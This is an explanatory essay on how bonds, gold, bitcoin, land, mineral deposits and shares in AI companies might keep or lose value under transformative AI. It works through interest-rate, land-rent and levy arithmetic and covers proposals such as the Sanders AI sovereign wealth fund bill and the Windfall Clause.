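Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 3%, repays everything at the end, and puts the money in bills. If the bills also earn 3%, the borrower breaks even, because the bills and the debt both grow to $243,000. If the real rate rises to 12.5% after five years, the bills grow to about $2.2 million and the debt is still $243,000.

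However, few people can borrow as cheaply as a government. At a real rate of 5%, the debt would grow to $432,000, and if rates never rose the borrower would be $189,000 short. Most loans also require monthly payments, which usually come from wages. A worker who borrowed because they expected transformative AI could be right, but lose their job to it and default before the investment paid off. Someone who put the money in shares could be forced to sell after a crash. Falling prices would also make debt in dollars more expensive in real terms. If prices dropped by 10% in a year, a 7% mortgage would have a real interest rate of almost 19%.

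Pension funds and insurers that owe fixed sums decades from now hold some of the long bonds. When interest rates jump, they lose less than the fall in bond prices suggests, because the present value of what they owe falls too. The people they owe would bear the loss, as their pensions would become tiny relative to the economy.

### Whether the government can pay

The US Treasury is a large long-term borrower, so a growth boom should help it. Its debt is roughly equal to one year of US output. If output grew by 20% in a year and the average real interest cost were 4%, the debt would fall to about 87% of output, before counting any new deficit.

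But rates might rise before growth does, since they depend on what people expect. About a third of the government's marketable debt matures within a year, and the Treasury has to refinance it at the new rate. If all the debt had been refinanced at a real rate of 10% while growth was still 3%, the debt would grow almost 7% a year relative to output, even if taxes covered all other spending.

Taxes are the other difficulty. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $55 and owners $45. If the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it collects $23.25. If AI then raises output to $110 but halves wages to $27.50, revenue falls to about $20.60, just as more people need help. If output later grows to $1,000 and workers receive a tenth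 of it, the government collects $165. That is about seven times the original revenue, but 16.5% of output instead of 23%.

A government in that position would probably tax owners more, including the owners of AI companies. It could also tax bond interest, which would hurt lenders without breaking any promise to them. A government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to repay its debts, so its lenders have more reason to fear inflation than default.

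TIPS protect against inflation as long as the government honors the adjustment. The United States has broken a similar promise. Its bonds once guaranteed payment in gold dollars of a fixed weight, but Congress canceled that guarantee in 1933, and the government cut the dollar's gold content by 41% the next year. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no power to cancel the promise on the government's own bonds, but it awarded no damages to the bondholder who had sued because he had not shown an actual loss.

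### If AI makes goods cheap

Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary", according to Blockworks. If machines produce far more goods and total spending stays the same, prices must fall. Before that happens, the rush to build data centers could make chips and electricity more expensive. Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, argues that central banks can keep their current goals but will find it harder to tell a temporary boom from a lasting change in what the economy can produce.

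Central banks would probably resist falling prices, since most aim for inflation of about 2%. Their policy greatly affects the value of nominal claims. Suppose a nominal bond yields 5.3%, with interest reinvested at the same rate, while real output grows by 20% a year. If the central bank keeps inflation at 2%, the dollar value of output grows by 22.4% a year, and after ten years the lender's share of output is 22% of what it was at the start.

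In *Less Than Zero*, the economist George Selgin argues for letting prices fall as productivity rises, so that everyone benefits through cheaper goods. If a central bank followed that advice and kept total spending growing at 4% a year, prices would fall by about 13% a year. The same bond would end up with 113% of its original share, and even banknotes would keep 68% of theirs. No major central bank has such a policy, and it would be very hard on people with mortgages if their incomes did not keep up.

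### Gold

Gold has no issuer who can default or print more of it. It produces no income, so its owner depends on what the next buyer will pay. The share of output that an owner's gold can buy depends on the fraction of the world's gold they own and the value of all gold relative to output.

The value of all gold could keep up with output if people always kept a fixed share of their wealth in it, such as 2%. High real interest rates would make that expensive, because when bills pay 21% after inflation, people who hold gold instead give up 21% a year. Gold fell from $850 an ounce in January 1980 to about $300 in mid-1982, when American interest rates were very high. But gold doesn't always fall when real rates rise. Between early 2022 and October 2025 it rose from about $1,800 to over $4,000, even though real rates rose too. Part of the rise came from central banks, which bought more gold after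 Western governments froze Russia's reserves.

Over the long run, gold has kept its purchasing power much better than its share of output. An ounce cost $20.67 in 1900. At $4,000, it bought about five times as much as it did then, but American output had grown more than fortyfold, so an ounce's value as a share of that output had fallen by nearly nine-tenths.

Chow and colleagues note that commodities could become extremely valuable if AI can replace labor but not raw materials. This is a better argument for copper than for gold, since industry uses only a small part of mined gold and most of the rest goes into jewelry, bars and coins. The supply of gold could also grow faster. Miners add about 1.7% a year to the gold already above ground, so after ten years an owner's share of the total falls to 84% of what it was. If robots made deep or poor deposits worth mining and the total grew by 10%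 a year, the share would fall to 39%. In 2025 the startup Marathon Fusion proposed turning mercury into gold inside fusion reactors, which would produce about five tonnes a year for each gigawatt of electricity. Nobody has built such a reactor, but a thousand gigawatts of capacity would more than double the amount of new gold each year.

Governments can also force people to give up gold, even though it has no issuer. In 1933 the American government ordered people to sell it most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and less than a year later it raised the official price to $35. Americans could not freely own gold bars again until the end of 1974.

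### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's supply is more certain than gold's. Its software limits the total to 21 million coins, of which about 20 million already exist, and a higher price cannot speed up the creation of the rest. So an owner's share of the total will hardly shrink. But the limit doesn't guarantee demand, because anyone can create a competing currency. AI agents might use bitcoin to pay each other, but they could do that without holding much of it for long, or use digital dollars instead. Bitcoin also lost about 64% of its value in 2022 as interest rates rose, which is a poor sign for an asset that would have to compete with real rates of 10% or 20%.

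Owning bitcoin means knowing a secret number, called a private key, that authorizes payments. Anyone who could calculate that key from public information on the network could take the coins, and no one could reverse the theft the way a bank sometimes can.

AI has made this risk harder to judge. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break, so its users will eventually need to switch to quantum-resistant signatures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for such signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. In November an internal Claude model found a quantum attack on some problems that underlie other replacements. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that this attack does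 not break the current American standards, but expects it to improve.

None of those published attacks breaks bitcoin's present signatures. But The Record reported in December 2026 that American officials had urged a faster switch to new cryptographic methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the discoveries affect bitcoin.

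A bank can replace its encryption on its own authority, while bitcoin's users have to agree on a change and then move their coins. People who have lost their keys can't move theirs. The other users would have to either freeze those coins, which would break bitcoin's principle against confiscation, or let the first thief who could calculate the keys take the coins and sell them.

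## Land and natural resources

Land is scarce, and it earns an income because farmers, households and companies need somewhere to work and live. Gold and bitcoin are also scarce, but their owners depend almost entirely on what the next buyer will pay. A land title gives its holder the right to use a plot, rent it out and keep other people off it. The holder doesn't rely on a borrower to repay a debt, but still needs a registry to record the title and courts to enforce it.

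### Why progress can enrich landowners

David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains rent with three grades of farmland that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter was a measure of grain) from the same labor and equipment. While the population is small, everyone farms the best land and nobody pays rent. When people need more food and start to farm the second grade, a farmer will pay up to 10 quarters to be on the best land instead. Once they need the third grade as well, the best land earns 20 quarters in rent and the second grade earns 10, so the landowners' income rises without any work on their part.

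Better farming can reverse a rise in rent. If a new manure lets the best two grades of land feed everyone, farmers abandon the third, and rent on the best land falls back to 10 quarters of grain. In Ricardo's account, progress enriches landowners only when it adds more to the demand for land than it saves by making land more productive.

The American journalist Henry George argued in "The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth", a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), that every labor-saving invention increases the demand for land, because it leads people to produce more and producing more takes more land. He gave the example of a man who had once boiled his own beans and now kept a town house, country estates and racehorses. George held that supplying this man took at least a thousand times as much land as when he was poor. He concluded that if machines ever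 did all the work, wages and interest would fall to nothing and "rent would take everything".

The prediction about interest is doubtful, since people may refuse to build machines that earn them nothing. Albrecht's savers require a return of 3% to 5% a year. The rest of the argument depends on whether a much richer economy would need much more land.

### Plots, quartz and other things in fixed supply

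Economists often use "land" to mean any input that nature provides and people cannot make more of, including mineral deposits, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ricardo excluded mines because a mine's tenant pays for ore that is used up, while a field remains after the harvest.

After transformative AI, a natural resource could earn its owners a larger share of output if growth depends on it and it has no good substitute. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz used in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon for chips. If nothing could replace that quartz, and a shortage of chips was holding back the whole economy, the mines' owners could charge an enormous price for the same rock they sell today. Synthetic quartz limits what they can charge because manufacturers could use it instead, though it costs more. A suburban lot or an acre of desert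 is also in fixed supply, but the economy can easily grow without it.

### When land's share of income rises

A simple model shows how much depends on substitution. Suppose capital K, which includes machines that do all the work, and a fixed amount of land N produce output Y:

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + b × N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and land, and a and b are constants. If markets are competitive, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Dividing land's total income by capital's then gives:

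land income / capital income = (b/a) × (N/K)^((σ−1)/σ)

If capital grows m-fold and land stays the same, this ratio changes by a factor of m^((1−σ)/σ). When land starts with 5% of income, the ratio is 5/95, or about 0.053. If capital then grows 100-fold and σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises 100-fold to 5.3, and land's share of income becomes 5.3/6.3, or 84%.

| Elasticity | Land's share of income | Growth of output | Growth of landowners' income |
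|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 17-fold | 282-fold |
| 0.9 | 8% | 74-fold | 120-fold |
| 1 | 5% | 79-fold | 79-fold |
| 1.25 | 2% | 86-fold | 35-fold |
| 2 | 0.5% | 91-fold | 10-fold |

George's prediction nearly comes true in the top row, but land is such a tight bottleneck there that output could never grow more than 20-fold, however many machines people built. In the bottom row, landowners become ten times richer, but their share of output falls by nine-tenths.

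### What the estimates say

Most evidence on this elasticity comes from buildings. Economists measure how much more builders construct per acre where land is expensive. If land costs twice as much, an elasticity of 1 means they construct twice as much per acre, and an elasticity of 0.5 means they construct only 41% more.

Older estimates of the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs in housing range from below 0.1 to slightly above 1, with an average of perhaps 0.5. Albouy and Ehrlich (2012), in *Housing Productivity and the Social Cost of Land-Use Restrictions*, also found that builders in American cities have limited ability to substitute other inputs for land, and that land typically makes up a third of the cost of housing. But Ahlfeldt and McMillen (2014) argue that many estimates are too low and that the true value is closer to 1. Sales of bare plots in cities are rare,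 so researchers often rely on rough appraisals, and the errors in these land prices hide part of builders' response to them. Adachi (2025), in *Estimating the housing production function with unobserved land heterogeneity*, points to another source of bias, which is that steep or badly drained plots need more construction spending and most researchers cannot tell which plots these are.

Some newer estimates of the elasticity are above 1. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) cites 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial buildings in the county around Pittsburgh, and about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. The elasticity can also change as technology improves. *Tall Buildings and Land Values* (Ahlfeldt and McMillen, 2018) found that building heights in Chicago became much more responsive to land prices between 1870 and 2010.

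An elasticity near 1 would leave land's share of income about unchanged, but these studies only cover how builders combine land with construction. Land's share across the whole economy also depends on whether people keep buying things that need land, and so far they have spent a shrinking part of their income on them. Hirano and Toda add that an elasticity below 1 would have made interest rates rise without limit as other inputs became more productive than land, which has not happened.

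Land prices could keep up with the economy for a while even if rents did not, because people buy land to store their savings. In Hirano and Toda's model, young workers put a constant fraction of their wages into land, so its price grows as fast as wages and keeps rising relative to its rent. If AI lowered wages relative to output, the same relationship would lower land prices relative to output too, unless the owners of AI kept their savings in land.

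### Housing and the past rise in capital's share

Landowners seem to have gained in recent history. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studied seven rich countries from 1948 to 2010 and subtracted depreciation from capital's income. Housing's part of capital's share rose from about 3% of private income to 9%, while the part from all other businesses fell from 23% to 20%. The whole long-run increase in capital's share therefore came from housing, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Rognlie thought scarcity explained this increase better than the accumulation of wealth, Thomas Piketty's explanation. In Rognlie's account, building became more expensive and land scarcer, and people kept paying because they were reluctant to live in less space.

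Researchers disagree about whether the modern rise in capital's share of income was really a gain for land. *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land*, a page on a wiki that promotes Henry George's ideas, collects research on both sides. Knoll, Schularick and Steger found that house prices in 14 countries were roughly flat after inflation for eight decades, then rose sharply after 1950, mostly because of land. Kerspien, Madsen and Strulik instead emphasize the rising price of buildings. Looking beyond housing, Autor and colleagues attribute workers' falling share to the growth of very profitable "superstar" companies, and Barkai attributes it to higher pure profits since the 1980s.

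These findings partly describe different periods. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, and in Rognlie's American data, changes in companies' markups over their costs explain most of both the fall and the recovery. The increase in capital's share since 1948 therefore comes mainly from housing, while the increase since about 1980 also reflects a large rise in corporate profits.

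The housing gains came from workers with rising wages competing for homes near good jobs, in cities that restricted building. AI could weaken that competition, because many of these workers could no longer afford the homes if their wages fell.

### What might stay scarce

In June 2026 Patel asked Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, what would remain scarce once machines could make almost everything. Imas suggested the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but no less for the AI one.

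Trammell expects machines to keep producing new things that people want. As people grew richer in the past, they found new things to buy and the share they spent on singers stayed negligible, though a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that the rich would tire of yurts, yogurt and horses and spend the rest of their money on singers. Both economists, Trammell and Imas, said it could go either way, and Imas complained that nobody has good data on what people would pay to keep humans involved.

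Neither Imas nor Trammell expects ordinary housing to be the main bottleneck. Patel argued that a house is especially ill suited to producing AI or robots, because its land is valuable mainly for being near other people. If Imas is right about what people will want, land near therapists, teachers and theaters could stay expensive. The future Trammell describes would need machines, which require electricity and metals.

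### A house in an office city

AI could reduce the value of both a house and the land under it. If robots make construction cheap, an old building is worth less because a new one costs less to build. The land's value depends on what people gain by living there.

A programmer who earns $150,000 in San Francisco and could earn $110,000 in a cheaper city they like equally well would pay up to $40,000 a year more to live in San Francisco. A buyer who wants a 5% return would pay $800,000 for a constant $40,000 a year. If AI halves both salaries, the difference falls to $20,000 and the location is worth $400,000. If higher interest rates also lead buyers to demand a 10% return, it is worth $200,000.

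Detroit shows how far property prices can fall when a city loses jobs. The city lost nearly two-thirds of its people between 1950 and 2020, as carmakers moved factories elsewhere and automated them. Houses last for decades, so the supply could not shrink as fast as demand, and in 2009 many sold for less than $10,000. New York also lost most of its factory jobs, but its land values recovered because banks and other office employers hired people instead. If AI took over office work, a city like New York would need another new source of jobs, and transformative AI might do that work too.

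Remote work left about a third of San Francisco's office space empty by 2024, but the city's apartment rents rose faster than those of most large American cities in 2025, as AI companies hired. The people building AI are bidding up land there for now, although their work could eventually make it cheaper. Homes in a city with a good climate, or near family and friends, should hold their value better than homes whose main advantage is a short commute.

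### A site with electricity

AI directly raises demand for powered sites, which are plots with a large grid connection and permission to build a data center. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, land for them has sold for more than $2 million an acre, compared with an average of $5,830 an acre for American cropland in 2025.

Developers planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus on about 1,100 acres in Abilene, Texas, which works out to nearly 800 H100 chips an acre. At $2 million an acre, land would add only about $2,600 to the cost of each $40,000 chip, so builders could pay far more for it. In the earlier example of a site shortage, the owner could earn up to $10,000 per chip above cost each year, or almost $8 million an acre. Even the Virginia prices are tiny by comparison, so buyers evidently expect either more sites to become available or power companies and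 chipmakers to take most of the surplus.

The land itself is easy to replace. A developer can build in another county, or install gas turbines and solar panels beside the data center instead of waiting for the grid. An owner who bought empty land nearby, hoping for a grid connection, might wait years and never get one.

Land in office cities could lose value while sites with enough electricity for data centers gain it. Land in San Francisco earns rent in Ricardo's sense because it is a better place for skilled people to meet than the next-best city, and a powered site earns rent because its electricity supply is better than the next-best site's. When a company replaces 1,000 office workers with AI, it gives up their office space, and the workers stop bidding for homes nearby. The AI can run in Texas, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second rarely matters. Trading firms are an exception,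 and they pay to put their computers beside a stock exchange's. Landowners as a group could lose from this shift, since it is much easier to prepare another powered site than to create another San Francisco.

### Farmland

Farmland is the closest thing to the land Ricardo had in mind, and better farming has reduced its value relative to national output, roughly as Ricardo said it could. American corn yields have risen from under 30 bushels an acre in the 1930s to about 180. The value of farm real estate fell from about 80% of a year's national output in 1900 to about 12% now, although the number of acres has hardly changed. Landowners still became richer and collected rent every year.

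AI could also reduce the farmland needed for food through better seeds, robots that tend each plant separately, or meat grown in factories, since people can only eat so much. Henry George argued that the rich use land in other ways, and today roughly a third of American corn becomes ethanol for fuel. But an acre of solar panels produces about 30 times as much energy as the ethanol from an acre of corn. Solar developers often offer $1,000 or more a year for an acre near a power line, while the average acre of cropland rented for $161 in 2025. Farmland that can become an energy site therefore has a better chance of keeping its share of output than the best soil far from the grid.

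At 2025 prices, renting out farmland earned a landlord about 2.8% a year before taxes and expenses. That is slightly less than inflation-linked government bonds paid in late 2026, so buyers must expect rents to grow or want the land for something else. Without rent growth, farmland would behave like a bond that never matures, and if investors came to demand a real return of 21%, an acre renting for $161 would be worth about $770.

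### A copper or uranium deposit

In the United States, the owner of a plot often owns the minerals under it. In most other countries the state owns them, and a mining company has only a license. In 2025, Niger nationalized a uranium mine run by the French company Orano.

AI needs copper for cables, transformers and power plants. The Copper Development Association estimates that a data center uses about 27 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, another 100 gigawatts of data centers would need 2.7 million tonnes, about 12% of what the world's mines produce in a year. That much would be hard to supply all at once, because a new mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to production. The price of copper rose from about $9,000 a tonne in early 2025 to over $13,000 in January 2026, but AI demand explains at most part of the increase. An accident at a huge Indonesian mine and a rush to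 ship metal to the United States before possible tariffs also contributed.

When copper becomes expensive, power companies can use aluminum. Aluminum cables are thicker but weigh about half as much for the same current. Telephone companies have already replaced much of their copper with glass fiber.

Uranium has no good substitute in existing reactors, and it is a small part of their costs. At $80 a pound, it adds only about half a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, so operators will pay several times more before they shut down. Prices can therefore jump, as they did in 2007, when uranium reached $136 a pound. Kazakhstan then more than tripled its production in six years, and by late 2016 the price was below $20. Seawater contains far more uranium than all known deposits. Extracting it would cost several times the usual market price, but mine owners could not charge more than that for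 long.

High interest rates also hurt the owner of a mineral deposit. The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out in 1931 that ore left in the ground earns its owner only the rise in its value. If savings earn 21% a year, an owner has no reason to delay mining unless the profit on each tonne also grows by 21% a year, which would multiply it almost sevenfold in ten years. Otherwise owners mine as fast as they can, and the current price of ore falls.

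### Ways around scarcity

Taller buildings let more people share the same plot. Ahlfeldt, Baum-Snow and Jedwab (2026), in *The Skyscraper Revolution*, estimate that removing height limits in every city would lower the total value of land by 3.9%. This modest effect would probably be larger if robots made tall buildings cheap. Landowners as a group therefore have a reason to support height limits, even though the owner of a single plot would gain from permission to build higher. Much of the scarcity in expensive cities comes from law, so the value of land there depends partly on what future voters will allow.

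Predictions of shortage have often been wrong because people found new deposits and developed new materials. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice, including copper, would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Their combined price fell by more than half. Simon was also lucky, since Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

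Data centers could also move into the sea or into orbit. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that computing in space could match the energy costs of data centers on Earth if launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram, well below today's prices. Such a drop would limit the rent that owners could charge for any powered site on the ground. In the very long run, though, growth could make even deserts scarce. Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would produce roughly 250 times the energy people use now. Energy use growing by 20% a year would reach that level in about 30 years.

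People may also spend more of their money on virtual goods, which need electricity and chips but hardly any space. Making virtual land scarce has not worked well so far, since anyone can start another virtual world. In 2021 an investor paid about $2.4 million for plots in Decentraland, an online world with a fixed number of them, and prices there later fell by more than 80%.

### Why land is easy to tax

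A landowner cannot move or hide a plot, whereas an AI company can move its headquarters or its chips. Many countries also restrict foreign ownership of land. Henry George wanted governments to raise their revenue from a land value tax, a yearly tax on what a plot would be worth without its buildings. The owners of a parking lot and a skyscraper on equal, adjacent plots would pay the same amount, so the tax would not discourage building.

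Landlords could not pass a land tax on to their tenants, because tenants already pay as much as the location is worth to them and the tax does not reduce the number of plots. This follows from Ricardo's explanation that farmers pay rent because corn is expensive, so rent is a result of the corn price rather than its cause.

The owner at the time of the announcement bears nearly the whole cost. If a plot earns a constant rent R, buyers want a return i, and the yearly tax is a fraction t of the plot's price, then:

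price = R/(i + t)

A plot of land that earns $5,000 a year in rent is worth $100,000 if buyers require a 5% return. An annual tax of 5% of the land's value lowers its price to $50,000 and collects $2,500 a year, half of the rent. Later buyers lose nothing, because the lower price offsets the tax. A 20% tax would lower the price to $20,000 and collect 80% of the rent.

Governments have rarely gone that far. Assessors struggle to separate the value of land from the value of buildings, and homeowners, who would owe the tax, are a large group of voters. In the Patel interview, Imas also doubted that the tax would raise enough money to share the gains from AI. He is right if land earns 5% of income or less. If it earned 84%, a land tax could raise enough, and people with no land or wages would have a strong reason to vote for one. Even if the government then took 80% of all rent, landowners would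 keep about 17% of total income, more than three times the share they started with.

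## A government that takes part of the shares

A land tax takes part of the income from something its owner cannot move. In 2026, American politicians also discussed taking shares in AI companies. The most far-reaching proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on June 18. It would put half of every large American AI company into a public fund and give the companies nothing in return.

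### How the Sanders bill would work

The tax covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from large AI models, AI data centers, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Both Anthropic and Nvidia would owe it. A company just above the threshold would owe half of its shares, while one just below it would owe nothing.

Companies would pay in newly issued shares. To give the government a fraction f of a company that has N shares, the company must issue:

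new shares = N × f/(1 − f)

To give the government half of the company, the company would have to double its number of shares. Someone who owned 1% would then own 0.5%. When Anthropic sold shares in November, the buyers' money made up for the dilution. Here the government pays nothing, so the value of the holding also falls by half.

The tax is "one-time" only for the shares that exist when it begins. Whenever a company later issued shares, including shares to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 200 shares after paying the initial tax, so each share is worth 50 cents. It then sells 10 new shares to investors and gives 10 to the fund. Investors who understand this will pay only about 47.6 cents a share, and every existing share falls to the same price, a loss of nearly 5%. Without the rule, selling 10 shares at 50 cents would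 cost existing shareholders nothing. The loss could matter a great deal to developers that need as much outside money as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its representatives could lawfully put these goals ahead of other shareholders' financial interests. If the representatives gave up a fifth of a company's profits to protect jobs, the person who once owned 1% would have a claim on 0.4% of the original profits.

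The fund would receive half of each class of stock, including half of the Anthropic shares that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the board. The trust and the commission would presumably have to agree on directors. At other companies, buybacks could end the even split. If a company with 100 private and 100 public shares bought back 10 of the private ones, the fund would own 53% without buying any shares.

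Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the AI part would owe the tax. No company in another line of business could hold the new AI company. Read literally, that rule would force Amazon to give up its 14.6% of Anthropic and Microsoft its 27% of OpenAI.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, showed no further action and no cosponsors. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

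### Where $1,000 a person would come from

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout from the fund could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 343 million people in the United States.

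Raising the cash for the payout would be harder. The bill forbids any payout that would require selling shares, and Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from company dividends. Other shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. For Nvidia, 5% of its late-November value is about $200 billion, or three-quarters of its yearly profit. For Anthropic, 5% of its value at listing is about $75 billion, more than its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If AI companies paid dividends averaging 1% of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

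Congress would also have to approve the spending each year, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of checks. An American's claim on the fund would depend entirely on what Congress decided.

### OpenAI's offer and the stakes the government already has

OpenAI has reportedly proposed something much smaller. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had suggested that its American rivals do the same, according to a Reuters account carried in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer of 1% to 5% for a public wealth fund.

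The 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. Talks on the plan were at an early stage in July, and it might need an act of Congress. When Anthropic went public in November, it set aside none of its five classes of stock for the government.

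President Trump likes the general idea. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

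The government has instead acquired stakes one company at a time. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, took no board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By mid-2026 it had also taken stakes in nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, and held a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. According to Deutscher, the golden share lets the government veto some decisions, such as closing a plant. Unlike the Sanders bill, each of these deals gave the company something in return, which was money or, for U.S. Steel, approval of its merger with Nippon Steel. Existing shareholders may have lost a little or even gained.

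### What a holder of 1% would keep

A government can also tax profits or wealth each year and leave the shares with their owners. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, so an investor who owns 1% of it is entitled to $500 million. The table shows what part of the company's total profit the investor could still claim after ten years under four levies, ignoring other taxes and dilution.

| Levy | If profits stay at $50 billion | If profits grow tenfold | Who mostly pays |
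|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares, once | 0.95% | 0.95% | Owners when investors first expect it |
| 50% of the shares, once | 0.50% | 0.50% | Owners when investors first expect it |
| 50% yearly tax on profits above $50 billion | 1.00% | 0.55% | Owners in very profitable years |
| 2% yearly wealth tax, paid by selling shares | 0.82% | 0.82% | Taxable owners, for as long as they hold wealth |

The profits tax is the mildest levy for someone who worries mainly that AI companies will do badly, because it takes nothing in that case. But if an AI company takes over a large part of the economy, the tax costs nearly as much as the Sanders bill.

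A profits tax is also easier to avoid. A developer can spend all its revenue on more computing and report no profit for years while its value rises, as Anthropic's recent accounts suggest. A government that owns shares keeps its claim on whatever that spending eventually earns.

The 2% wealth tax takes about 34 years to remove half of a holding. It takes a larger fraction of the income from assets with low returns. An asset that earns 5% a year loses 40% of its income to the tax, while one that earns 20% loses only 10%. In a boom, the owner of a bank deposit would therefore lose a larger fraction of their income than the owner of a successful AI company.

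Wealth taxes usually depend on where the owner lives. In late 2025 a union of California health workers proposed a ballot measure that would impose a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. A Californian with $29 billion of Anthropic shares, roughly what each founder has, would owe about $1.4 billion, while a Texan with the same shares would owe nothing. To discourage people from leaving, the measure applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, long before the state could hold a vote. Some billionaires made arrangements to leave before that date. Shareholders could not avoid the Sanders bill by moving, because it dilutes everyone's shares, including those of pension funds and foreigners.

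Future investors would bear part of the Sanders tax too. It applies to each new AI company that passes the sales threshold, so anyone funding a startup would expect to lose half their stake if it succeeded. Investors might also doubt that a government would stop after one levy. If they expected it to take another half every 20 years, the effect would be close to a 3.4% yearly wealth tax.

### How prices fall before a levy becomes law

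Shareholders can lose money on a levy that never passes. If a company is worth V without the levy, and investors see a probability q that the government will take a fraction f of it, then roughly:

price today = V × (1 − q × f)

If investors learn that a company worth $1 trillion faces a 20% chance of a 50% levy, its price falls to $900 billion. If the levy then passes, the price drops another 44%, to $500 billion. If it fails, the price recovers by 11%. As with a land tax, whoever owned the shares before the news bears the expected loss, and later buyers break even on average.

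The formula understates the loss if governments are more likely to act against very successful companies. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion, for an average of $2.45 trillion. The chance of a 50% levy is 5% in the lower-value outcome and 60% in the higher-value one. The overall chance of a levy is about 10%, so the formula gives a discount of about 5%. The correct discount is 25%, because the levy is much more likely in the outcome that accounts for most of the developer's average value. This is the most damaging kind of tax risk for an investor who bought the shares to keep up with an AI boom.

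### Two earlier windfall taxes

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government taxed the utilities that its Conservative predecessors had privatized. It argued that they had been sold too cheaply. For most of them, the tax was:

tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − value at privatization)

The profit average covered the first four years after privatization. A company sold for £1 billion that went on to earn £200 million a year would owe 23% of £0.8 billion, or £184 million, slightly less than one year's profit. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. Because it was based on past profits, companies could not reduce it by changing their behavior. It fell on whoever owned the shares in 1997, and many of the people who had bought them cheaply had already sold at a gain. Labour had promised the tax before the election, so more recent buyers had probably paid somewhat less for their shares.

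The American tax on crude oil, enacted in 1980, was tied to future prices instead. Officials expected it to raise about $393 billion, but oil prices fell, and it raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. The shortfall partly reflected well on the design, since owners paid less when their windfall disappeared. But it would be a problem for a government that had already promised the money to people without wages.

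### Promising to share before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. In its example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that.

With world output at $120 trillion, a developer that earned $12 trillion a year would owe about $2.2 trillion under the clause, or 18% of its profit. Someone who owned 1% of the company would effectively keep a claim on 0.82% of that profit. A developer with Nvidia's current profit would owe only about $1.5 billion a year. The thresholds rise with world output, so a company would owe a large share of its profit only if that profit were large relative to world output. If output grew tenfold, the developer earning $12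 trillion would owe less than 1% of its profit.

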